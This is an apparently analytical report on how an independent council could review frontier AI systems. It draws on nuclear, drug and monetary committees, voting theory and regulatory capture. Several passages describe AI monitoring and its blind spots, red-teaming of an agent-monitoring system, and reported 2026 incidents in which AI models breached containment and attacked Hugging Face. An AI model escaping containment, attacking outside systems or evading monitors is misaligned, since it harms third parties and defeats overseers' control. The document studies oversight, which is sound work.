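A 1957 law, reproduced in Justia's *2014 US Code* (2014), established the US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, with up to 15 members serving four-year terms. The committee advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors and appoints the committee's members. When a company asks the NRC to approve a standard reactor design, federal rules require the committee to report on the parts that concern safety, and neither the company nor the NRC's staff can skip this review. According to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, support staff plan the committee's meetings and prepare members for technical discussions,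 but a 2025 executive order limited the committee's work to the legal minimum.

The NRC's staff examine an application first and write a safety evaluation. Subcommittees then go through the details with the applicant and the staff. The full committee agrees on a letter to the NRC and publishes it. Its meetings are generally open to the public, except for discussions of trade secrets and similar material. The staff answer in writing, and the NRC's *ACRS 2020 Letter Reports* shows that they replied to several letters from spring 2020 within two to five weeks.

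NuScale, which designs small reactors, applied for approval at the end of 2016. According to its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards first reviewed the NRC staff's evaluation chapter by chapter. It then concentrated on five subjects that cut across several chapters, where a reader of any one chapter might miss a problem.

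One of these subjects was boron, which is dissolved in the cooling water to absorb neutrons and help keep the reactor shut down. When the water boils, most of the boron stays behind, and the steam condenses elsewhere as nearly pure water. If enough of that water flowed back into the core, the chain reaction could restart and damage the fuel.

NuScale's own design process had missed part of this problem. According to the NRC, the committee commented on the design at a meeting on 18 February 2020, and nine days later NuScale wrote an internal report on what had gone wrong. The company then added holes to the structure above the core so that the water would mix better, and it changed the conditions that trigger emergency cooling. Lu (2020), an NRC reviewer, wrote in *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events* that NuScale made these changes to address the committee's comments.

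NuScale presented the new design on 3 June. Members asked what would happen if, after emergency cooling had started and the water level had fallen below the new holes, an operator trying to restore normal conditions pushed diluted water into the core. Their questions led Lu to calculate several such cases. He estimated that they could damage the core between once in 30,000 and once in 3 million years of operation, and he refused to endorse the relevant parts of the staff's evaluation. That was his personal view, and the staff officially concluded that these events would not damage the core.

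In its letter of 29 July, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended approving the design but did not completely agree with the staff about boron. It wanted more analysis and asked to review the plan for recovering from an event involving boron before anyone received a licence to build a plant. The staff replied in August. In October the committee wrote that it disagreed with the reply on three points and would return to the subject when a company applied for a licence.

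NuScale later submitted a more powerful version of the reactor, with additional holes and a supply of boron that dissolves into the water once emergency cooling starts. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale US460 Small Modular Reactor* (2025) concluded that NuScale had resolved the concern.

The committee deserves only part of the credit. NRC staff had been questioning NuScale about boron since at least 2019, and in July 2020 Lu had suggested a built-in device for adding it. But the committee's questions prompted both the first redesign and Lu's calculations, and it kept the issue open for almost five years, though it had no power to veto the reactor. It sometimes got results faster. In September 2018 it sent a letter on the chapters about instrumentation and electric power, and four weeks later NuScale proposed changes to its application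 that, according to the NRC, would settle one of the recommendations.

An AI council could easily copy the public letters and written replies. The staff review behind them would be harder to copy, because the NRC's staff can demand information from an applicant and had spent years on this application before the committee wrote its final letter.

### The EU panel and its formal alert

The EU's AI panel also relies on a regulator's staff. When the AI Office asks it for an opinion, a member called the rapporteur can lead the work. The panel needs the secretariat's agreement to hold a hearing with outside groups. The European Commission says it will publish the panel's opinions except where this would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests.

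The panel can also act without a request. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. It can also do so if a model seems to meet the conditions for systemic risk, which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that an alert needs a simple majority and must give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. An alert allows the Commission to demand documents from the company, evaluate the model and request changes, but it does not itself restrict the model.

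The panel has a weaker right to information. A rapporteur who wants documents from a company needs the support of at least a third of the members, or 20 out of 60, and must show that the request is necessary and proportionate. The request then goes to the AI Office, which can refuse it. Without the documents, the panel may be unable to find out whether an alert is justified. The AI Office would find it harder to turn down an awkward request if it had to publish its reasons for each refusal.

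The panel's first known contribution to enforcement was a set of questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about the containment failures of 2026. According to the European Commission, the companies had to say in which cases their models had breached containment, whether any of these affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and security. Asking about all cases was sensible, since a company asked about one incident can answer fully without mentioning the others. On 23 November the panel was still scoping its first projects, on subjects such as cyber risk and loss of control, so it is too early to judge the quality of its opinions.

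### What a company's summary can hide

Suppose a company writes that its monitoring software catches 99 per cent of harmful actions by the AI agents that work on its computers. A council that sees only this summary can ask for clearer wording or a footnote about the method, but this mostly checks the presentation. Even if every word of the summary is true, the software may watch only 60 per cent of what the agents do. If harmful actions are spread evenly, it catches about 59 per cent of them. If employees look at only half of its warnings, they learn of about 30 per cent.

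To find the 30 per cent, somebody has to look at the monitoring system and talk to the people who run it. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, tried this at Anthropic in March 2026. Charnock and colleagues report that one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. This was a small pilot, but it suggests that even a short visit can find problems that a company's own staff have missed.

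A visit can also be too limited. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI that summer investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The terms of outside reviews have improved. In an earlier review, METR (2025) checked how OpenAI had tested whether attackers could retrain one of its models, gpt-oss-120b, to make it dangerous. METR made 17 recommendations, but the review was deliberately narrow and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish. In early 2026, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that no redacted information was important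 to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. Readers still have to trust METR on this, but that is better than having to trust the companies.

Charnock and colleagues recommend giving outside evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments. If the company refuses a request, it should give the evaluators a specific reason. They also want evaluators to work inside the company continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

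Companies have some good reasons to hesitate before hosting evaluators. Evaluators may come across valuable secrets unrelated to the assessment, and helping visitors takes employees' time. A company can reduce the first problem by supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting what they take out of the building. Part-time council members could not do on-site assessments themselves, so they would need a few analysts or an outside group that reports directly to them.

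### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, set out conditions for making such arrangements credible. These included private conversations with staff, direct contact with the company's board, and protection against lawsuits or loss of funding over unflattering findings.

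OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. It had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Depending on the task, the four organisations would see some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training).

Apollo planned to put six people inside OpenAI for four months. They would examine whether training had encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR's first task was to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding it for results. METR could set its own priorities, but only within that run.

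*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms for publishing its findings. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It cannot publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

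The rule on conversations has a reasonable purpose, because one employee may misunderstand a system or exaggerate a problem. But it also gives OpenAI influence over evidence that might embarrass it. If the company refused to confirm a claim, the public would know that something was missing but not what it was.

Critics objected more strongly to the limits on whom assessors could talk to. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to speak to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who was not on an approved list contacted Apollo, Apollo had to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and praised the choice of assessors, but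 thought the programme fell short of Altman's promise. He also thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work, since its findings were mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the list.

That reply doesn't deal with the main problem, which is that an assessor can ask to meet a particular engineer only if she already knows he has something to tell her. An engineer with a serious worry may also not want his employer to know he has raised it. The programme still provides far more than a written summary. A council could rely on these assessors for the training runs they had examined, but it would need its own way of hearing from employees.

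### The letter from three dismissed employees

In early October 2026, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, wrote to warn three of the company's oversight bodies about this. They wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by critics of the company who work with whistleblowers.

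Korbak, Wang and Balesni rejected this account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, when, according to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies for such work. Balesni had been working with other companies on an agreement to keep AI models' reasoning readable to monitors. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked OpenAI to end it, but the company didn't. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking information to the press.

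Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, since OpenAI has not published its evidence and the employees are defending their own conduct. The letter's main argument holds up fairly well either way. If employees don't know which conversations with outside experts could get them fired, the cautious ones will stop talking. The researchers asked OpenAI to set clear rules for such contacts and to keep its promise to give evaluators employee-like access.

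A council should not leave those rules to the reviewed party. Its charter could give every employee the right to answer the council's questions in private, and its contract with the company could forbid any punishment for doing so. Employees would still have to keep trade secrets from everyone else, and the protection would not cover leaks to a newspaper or a competitor, so a company could accept it without giving up control of its secrets.

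The council should also ask to interview some employees chosen at random. If it interviews only people who come forward, their managers may guess who complained. If it interviews 20 people from a safety team of 60, for example, a worried employee can speak without standing out.

### Who may edit the opinion

The company should see the draft before publication and send corrections in writing by a fixed date, because the council may have misread a test or included a detail that would help an attacker. The lead members can then fix errors and remove genuine secrets, and the secretariat can publish the company's remaining objections next to the opinion. Only members should change the conclusions. The AI Evaluator Forum similarly wants a time limit on redactions and a short list of permitted reasons, such as security and privacy.

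Governments have much more influence over the best-known summaries of climate science. When scientists working for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change finish a major report, they draft a Summary for Policymakers. Government representatives must then agree on its wording line by line, by consensus. The scientists attend and can reject a sentence that contradicts the full report. Governments accept the full report as a whole, without rewriting it.

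The summaries carry unusual authority because governments can hardly dismiss findings they have approved themselves. But one determined government can hold up a sentence until the others agree to weaken or drop it. At a meeting in Berlin in 2014, governments removed about three-quarters of the text on international cooperation from one summary, according to the economist Robert Stavins, who had helped lead work on the underlying chapter. The chapter kept the material, but far fewer people read the chapters than the summaries.

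This approach may suit a report that needs the support of nearly 200 countries. It would be a bad choice for a council that reviews a company's model, because the people who want a favourable opinion would be negotiating its wording. The reactor committee's practice is better, because the NRC's staff answer the committee's letter with their own and readers can compare the two.

### Secrecy, deadlines and workload

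A council on AI will handle information that it cannot publish, such as instructions for getting around a safeguard. It can put this information in a confidential annex and mark each place where it has cut text from the public opinion. Lu's report on the NuScale reactor marks its cuts with empty double brackets. Readers can then see that text is missing and roughly how important it might be, and a journalist or legislator can ask about it.

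The NuScale review took more than three and a half years from application to final letter. No AI company would wait that long, and the model would be out of date by then. For NuScale's second design, the committee saved time by concentrating on what had changed. A lead member for each chapter advised whether the full committee needed to look further. The committee held 70 per cent fewer meetings with NuScale and the NRC's staff than in the first review, and it wrote one letter, down from 28.

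An AI council could also begin with a list of changes since the last model, but it should rely on that list less. Engineers can usually say which parts of a reactor a new valve will affect, whereas more training can change an AI model's behaviour in ways its developers did not expect. The council should therefore repeat the most important tests on every new version, even if the company describes the update as minor.

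The review period should start only when the submission is complete, and the secretariat should pause it while the council waits for documents. Otherwise a company could send 5,000 pages on day 1 and the one important log on day 29.

Members' time limits the number of cases. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards said it issued 31 reports between its December 2018 meeting with the NRC's commissioners and the next one, and 11 of these concerned NuScale's application. Suppose the AI council takes 12 cases a year and a careful review takes each member 60 hours. If all 11 members reviewed every case this way, each would spend 720 hours a year, or 18 full working weeks. If only the two lead members spent 60 hours on each case and the others spent 15, the average would fall to about 280 hours per member, or seven weeks.

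Seven weeks is still a lot for someone with another job, and nine of the eleven members still rely heavily on the two lead members in every case. Those nine should at least read the company's evidence on the points the lead members disagree about, and any member should be able to ask for more time when the draft depends on a test she doesn't trust. If the council can't do this for 12 models, it should take fewer cases or get more staff.

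## Voting rules, dissent and the power to stop a decision

When the draft opinion is ready, the council must turn its members' views into one decision. Suppose nine members must decide whether an AI system is safe enough to release, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. Together they will probably do better than any one member alone, but a few bad votes or one shared mistake can remove that advantage.

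### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic result in 1785. Take an odd number of members, n, who are each right with probability p and whose errors are independent. The chance that a majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where k is the number of members who are right. For the council of nine, the formula adds up the chances that exactly five, six, seven, eight or nine members are right, which come to 90 per cent. If p is above one half, P rises towards 1 as the council grows, and 25 such members would be right 98 per cent of the time. If p is below one half, P falls towards 0.

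The theorem assumes that the question has a right answer, so it doesn't apply to deciding how much risk is acceptable. It also assumes that members are right more often than not. That is plausible for familiar problems, but a new kind of danger may mislead most experts in the same direction. If each member were right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority would be right just 27 per cent of the time, less often than a single member.

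Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because all nine members read the same file. Suppose that in a fifth of cases a flawed test leads all of them to the wrong answer, and that in the other cases each is right 87.5 per cent of the time. Each member is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, but the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time, and adding members cannot raise that figure. A unanimous vote gives no protection against this kind of shared error. Having different people run a second test adds more independence than appointing a tenth member who relies on the first test.

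Members who always vote wrongly, whether for money or out of loyalty, do disproportionate damage. With two of them on a council of nine, five of the other seven must be right, and the chance of a correct majority drops from 90 to 65 per cent, which is worse than one honest member deciding alone. With three, the chance drops to 42 per cent.

### How many votes approval should need

A council can protect itself against bought votes by requiring a supermajority, a threshold above half. The table shows how often a system would pass under three thresholds, first with nine honest members and then with two members paid to vote yes.

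| Votes needed | Safe system, all honest | Unsafe system, all honest | Safe system, two bought | Unsafe system, two bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 10% | 97% | 35% |
| 6 | 73% | 2.5% | 87% | 13% |
| 7 | 46% | 0.4% | 65% | 3% |

When two votes have been bought, requiring seven votes for approval reduces the chance that an unsafe system passes from 35 to about 3 per cent. But it also makes an honest council reject more than half of all safe systems. The public loses out if those systems would have helped doctors or found security flaws, though nobody can identify the people harmed.

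The best threshold depends on how much worse one error is than the other. Suppose half of all submitted systems are safe. After a vote of five to four in favour, the chance that the system is safe is 70 per cent, the same as after a single vote in favour, because the other eight votes cancel out. After six to three it is 93 per cent, and after seven to two it is almost 99 per cent. A rule that requires seven votes rejects systems that get six, even though they are 93 per cent likely to be safe. This makes sense if releasing an unsafe system is at least 13 times as bad as holding back a safe one. If it is more than 69 times as bad, even seven votes are too few.

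These figures depend on the share of submitted systems that is unsafe. If only one in ten is unsafe, 13 becomes 114 and 69 becomes 622. Bought votes change the figures in the other direction. If two of the seven yes votes were bought, the honest members split five to two, which is no stronger than an honest six to three. A seven-vote rule is therefore easiest to justify when a system could cause a catastrophe or the council has good reason to distrust some of its members, and it would be excessive for an ordinary product update.

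Requiring a supermajority for approval also makes it easy to block a system. Under the seven-vote rule, a competitor who bought two no votes would cut a safe system's chance of approval from 46 to 8 per cent, because all seven honest members would have to vote to approve it. A competitor who bought three could block any system, because only six votes would remain.

The charter must also say what happens when the council fails to agree. If a company needs approval before it can release a system, a deadlock keeps the system off the market. If the company may go ahead unless the council stops it, a high threshold makes an unsafe release harder to stop, which is the opposite of what the founder wanted. A council that needed seven votes to stop a release would stop an unsafe system only 46 per cent of the time if all its members were honest, and 8 per cent if two had sold their votes.

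One compromise is to let any three members delay a release for, say, two weeks of further testing, after which a simple majority decides. This would delay safe systems as often as a seven-vote rule rejects them, but a two-week delay does much less harm than a refusal. The tests would need to produce new evidence, because otherwise members would repeat their first vote.

Recusals also make a fixed threshold harder to meet. If two of nine members withdraw over conflicts of interest and approval still takes seven votes, each withdrawal has the same effect as a no vote. A safe system would then pass only 8 per cent of the time. If the threshold were a share of those voting, approval would take six votes out of seven, and the figure would rise to 33 per cent. Substitute members would avoid the problem, provided the council can find them.

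### Why members may not vote as they see it

All these calculations assume that each member votes according to her own reading of the evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) explained in *Convicting the Innocent* why a careful juror might not do so when conviction requires unanimity, and a similar argument applies to a seven-vote rule.

Suppose a member thinks the tests show that a system is unsafe. Her vote changes the result only if exactly six of the other eight members vote yes. In that case, six members have read the evidence as favourable and three, including her, have not, so the chance that the system is safe is 93 per cent, as after any six-to-three vote. She may therefore vote yes despite her doubts. If several members reason like this, the high threshold protects the public less than the table suggests.

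Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) found that many people in laboratory juries voted against their own evidence under a unanimity rule. The larger juries still convicted fewer innocent defendants under that rule than under a simple majority, so these votes weakened the rule's protection of the innocent but didn't remove it. Real councils can also reduce the problem by discussing the evidence before they vote, because members who have heard their colleagues' reasons don't have to guess them by imagining that their own vote is decisive.

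Another difficulty arises when a decision depends on several questions. Suppose a system is fit for release only if it is safe against biological misuse, safe against hacking and unlikely to escape control. On a council of nine, three members doubt the first point, three others the second and the remaining three the third. Each point passes by six votes to three, yet all nine members think the system should not be released. If the council decides by voting on each point separately, it will approve a release that every member opposes. It should vote on the release as a whole and publish the count on each point, so that the company knows what to fix.

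### Open, secret and simultaneous votes

Until 2007 the FDA's advisory committees often voted aloud, one member at a time. The agency then moved them to simultaneous voting because it was concerned that early votes influenced later ones. Members now vote by pressing a button, for instance. Staff then read each member's vote into the record, and members explain their reasons.

The order of voting can matter. Suppose the nine members vote in turn, hear the earlier votes but not the evidence behind them, and follow their own evidence whenever those votes are evenly balanced. If the first two both vote yes, the third should vote yes even if her own evidence points the other way, because it is two opinions against one. Everyone after her is in the same position. For an unsafe system, there is a 9 per cent chance that the first two are both wrong and all nine then approve it. Overall, the majority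 is right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent when everyone votes at once. Outsiders would also take a unanimous vote as much stronger evidence than it was.

Members of a real committee hear arguments as well as votes, so the effect should be smaller. In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, the economists Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord analysed the FDA committees' votes and found evidence that some members had followed those who voted before them. Simultaneous voting has almost no drawbacks, so even weak evidence of this kind is enough to recommend it.

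It is harder to decide whether to publish each member's vote. A secret ballot protects members from an angry employer or minister, and it stops someone who has bought a vote from checking that he got it. But it also hides the record of a member who votes carelessly or always favours the same company. The FDA conflict-of-interest studies were possible only because researchers could compare members' votes with their financial ties.

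The best-known evidence on openness comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. In 1993 its members learned that the staff had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the Federal Reserve began to publish them with a five-year delay. Members' formal votes were already public, but they could now expect the public to read their discussions too.

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chair's proposals. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) looked for benefits as well as costs. It used software to identify the topics in each speech, and compared newer members, who had more of a reputation to build, with experienced ones. After 1993, newer members came to the discussion of the economy better prepared but conformed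 more in the debate on interest rates. A measure of members' influence on later discussion suggested that the better preparation mattered more than the conformity.

These studies concern one committee with an unusually powerful chair, so a council on AI can't rely on them for much. They do suggest treating the discussion differently from the vote. A council could debate in private without a verbatim transcript, vote simultaneously, and publish each member's vote with a signed paragraph of reasons. If members face threats or dismissal over their votes, the council could publish the count and the reasons without names, but bias would then be harder to detect.

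### How often the drug regulator rejects advice

The FDA's committees can only advise, but the agency usually follows their recommendations. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) compared committee votes from 2008 to 2015 with the FDA's later decisions and found that the agency disagreed with 22 per cent of the recommendations. In about three-quarters of those disagreements, the agency was stricter than the committee.

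A later study by Daval and colleagues (2023), covering committee votes on drugs from 2010 to 2021, found that the FDA agreed with its committees in 88 per cent of cases. The agency approved 97 per cent of the new drugs that a committee had supported, but also a third of those that a committee had opposed. The FDA looks more lenient here than in the earlier study, but the two studies covered different decisions. The later one also followed drugs until 2022, so some approvals may have come after the maker supplied better evidence.

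The FDA's own reviewers study the same trials as its advisory committees and might have reached the same decisions without outside advice. The agency also chooses most of the cases it sends to a committee. High agreement between the FDA and its committees therefore does not prove that the committees have much influence. Cases where they disagree are better evidence of how much an advisory vote matters when the decision-maker wants something else.

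In November 2020 an FDA advisory committee considered aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Ten members voted that the main trial did not provide adequate evidence that the drug worked, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. Seven months later the FDA approved the drug because it reduced deposits of a protein in the brain, a basis for approval that the agency had not asked the committee to consider. Three members resigned. The vote gave doctors and insurers a public reason to doubt the drug, and few patients ever received it.

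### OpenAI's committee and its power to halt a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began with much less authority than it has now. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee, its job was to make recommendations to the full board, and its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI says the committee and the board reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model. Altman left the committee the same year, and Zico Kolter, head of the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

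OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's power to halt a release more secure. Kolter said they largely confirmed what the committee could already do (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). The committee belongs to the nonprofit, which appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests, according to the Delaware Department of Justice.

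The committee is less independent than these powers suggest. In November 2025, three of its four members also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to check. The fourth, Kolter, could attend that board's meetings and see its papers. If the committee halted a release that the company's directors wanted, most of its members would be overruling their own board. If the company then refused to obey, the nonprofit's directors could enforce the decision only by acting against a company board made up almost entirely of nonprofit directors.

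Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. He disclosed a little more when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the company's restructuring, quotes him as saying that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model. He also said that its requests for more information had delayed models on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

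This is evidence that the committee uses its power, but it is hard to judge without knowing which models the committee delayed, for how long and what changed in the meantime. The company may not have resisted because it respects the committee, or because the committee has asked only for things the company was willing to give.

The committee's part in the best-known case is unclear. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* presented the withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 as OpenAI's own choice. Jackson called the decision "seemingly unilateral" and did not mention the committee. The committee may have insisted on the decision, approved it or merely heard about it. A company that wanted credit for a strong internal check would have good reason to disclose the committee's role.

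It is also unclear what the committee knew before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face that summer. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation. But Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff for overseeing the company, and all the committee's members serve part-time. It also pointed out that OpenAI has never publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions or released the document that defines the committee's authority. The committee's veto would be of little use if members heard about a problem only after someone else had decided it wasn't a safety matter.

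In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. From 2017 to 2021 Christiano led OpenAI's research on making models behave as intended. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the same problem, and advised the US government on testing advanced models. He is keeping his government post but in that role will withdraw from all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations.

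His appointment gives the committee more technical knowledge and a second member from outside the company's board, where he is a non-voting observer. It also appears to meet OpenAI's promise to have at least two such directors within a year of the restructuring. But if the four earlier members have all stayed, three of the five still sit on both boards, enough to win any vote by simple majority.

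Christiano is unlikely to treat the job as a formality. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify. Because the committee's proceedings are confidential, outsiders can verify very little of what it does.

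### What Axon's board could do without a veto

Axon's ethics board could not block the company's decisions, but the company sometimes followed its advice. In 2019, after the board recommended against face recognition on police body cameras, Axon agreed not to sell it.

The arrangement broke down over drones in 2022. That spring, a majority of the board advised Axon against even a limited police trial of Taser-equipped drones. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the company announced that it would develop such drones for schools. Axon had not asked the board about this much broader plan, and the announcement prompted the nine resignations that Schuett and colleagues describe. Axon paused the project as news of the resignations came out.

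So the members did influence the company, at least for a time, but only by giving up their seats. Once they had left, they could not see the next plan or object to it. The threat of resignation is also weaker if only one or two members are willing to resign, because the company can replace them and describe the departures as personal. It works best when the members are well known, agree with each other and object to something specific.

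Axon's board would have benefited from a right to be consulted before any announcement. OpenAI's committee already has a veto and would gain more from staff, information and members who don't sit on the company's board. A binding vote matters most when a company is determined to go ahead and can bear the bad publicity. In less extreme cases, a recommendation published before the decision may achieve nearly as much.

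### Published dissents and written overrides

The council should always publish its vote count. If an opinion says only that the council approved a system, readers can't tell whether the vote was nine to nothing or five to four, and a five-to-four vote is worth no more than one member's opinion.

The council should let members who lose a vote publish their reasons with its opinion. Members of the American reactor committee can attach separate comments to its letters. A dissent is most useful when it makes a claim that others can test, such as "the monitoring system will miss attacks spread over several days". If the claim proves correct, the council knows whose judgement to take more seriously next time. A dissent can also show that members agree about the danger and disagree only about whether to accept it.

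Dissents can be misused. A member may write for journalists or future employers, and a company may quote a lone dissenter to discredit a sound majority. A council that fears this may water down its opinion until everyone can sign it, which hides the disagreement without resolving it. A short length limit and a chance for the majority to reply would mostly deal with members writing for outside audiences. The risk of a company exploiting a lone dissent is a reason to allow dissents in every case, so that a single one does not look like a crisis.

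When the decision-maker can reject the council's advice, the charter should require it to give written reasons for doing so. Under EU law, the European Commission must give a detailed explanation if it intends to depart from the European Medicines Agency's opinion on a drug. Under Britain's Climate Change Act, ministers must publish their reasons if they set an emissions limit different from the one their advisers recommended.

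Requiring written reasons can't stop a determined official. The FDA, for example, explained its approval of aducanumab at length. But written reasons can show whether an official disputes the evidence or accepts it and is willing to take the risk. An official who rejects a finding should have to point to an error or to better evidence, and one who accepts it but goes ahead anyway should have to say so under his own name, because the value judgement is his and he can't blame the experts if the decision goes wrong.

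The timing matters more for AI than for most products because nobody can recall the copies of a model once a company has published it for anyone to download. Reasons that appear a month later come too late to affect that decision. An override should take effect only after the reasons have been public for a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, with a shorter one for emergencies such as an urgent security fix. The official should respond to the main dissent as well as the majority opinion. Otherwise an official who agrees with a narrow majority could ignore the four members who thought the system was dangerous.

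## Capture and bribery by those under review

A company that expects to lose a vote can fix its product or try to influence the council members who vote. It might bribe or threaten them, let them hope for future jobs, control what they learn or overwhelm them with documents. It might also lead them to adopt its view of the world, sometimes without trying. A rule that prevents one of these may not prevent the others.

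### Why industries have the advantage

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which "is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His article became the founding text of capture theory, although it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

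The argument is that companies have more reason to pay attention than the public does. Suppose a rule costs 100 million consumers $5 each and earns five companies $100 million each. Few consumers will spend an evening studying the rule to save $5, while each company will hire lawyers and lobbyists. A council faces the same imbalance, because the company under review will read all of an opinion that most of the public will never open.

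Companies sometimes want strict review. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman notes that large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far better than small innovators can. A large AI developer might likewise welcome a slow, expensive review that a start-up could not afford. A council that keeps adding requirements may therefore be serving one of the companies it reviews.

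Stigler claimed too much, as an article in ProMarket argued on his theory's fiftieth anniversary. He proposed inferring a regulation's purpose from its effects, but almost every rule benefits somebody, so anyone looking for a winner can usually find one. His theory explains why companies try to influence a council and why they have an advantage, but it does not show that they always succeed.

### The price of three votes

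Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, analysed how a supervisor and a worker can cooperate against their employer. In the simplest case, if the supervisor finds evidence that would cost the worker $100, he will pay her up to $100 to hide it. The employer can prevent the deal by paying the supervisor more than $100 for the evidence, or by reducing the worker's potential loss. In a technology review, the council is the supervisor, the company is the worker, and the public or the appointing authority is the employer.

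*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) includes a supervisor who takes money not to investigate at all. In a council, this would be harder to prove than taking money to hide a result, because if a member never runs a test, there is no hidden result to find.

Suppose approval is worth $500 million to a company. Approval takes five votes and two of the council's nine members already favour it, so the company needs three more. A member who sells her vote has a 20 per cent chance of being caught, which would cost her $5 million in fines, legal fees and lost income. Her expected loss is 0.2 × $5 million, or $1 million. If she cared only about money, she would accept any bribe above that. The three votes would therefore cost the company about $3 million, or 0.6 per cent of its gain.

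In general, bribery pays when k × q × L is less than G, where k is the number of votes the company must buy, q the chance of exposure, L the member's loss if exposed and G the company's gain. Stricter rules raise the price, but not by enough:

| Rules | Cost of enough votes |
|---|---|
| As above | $3 million |
| Approval takes seven votes, so the company must buy five | $5 million |
| The chance of exposure is 60 per cent | $9 million |
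| Exposure costs each member $50 million | $30 million |
| All three changes together | $150 million |

With three votes to buy and a 20 per cent chance of exposure, the bribes would cost less than the approval is worth unless each member stood to lose at least $833 million if exposed. Hardly anyone has that much to lose. Making exposed members give back the bribe would make little difference, since each would then demand $1.25 million.

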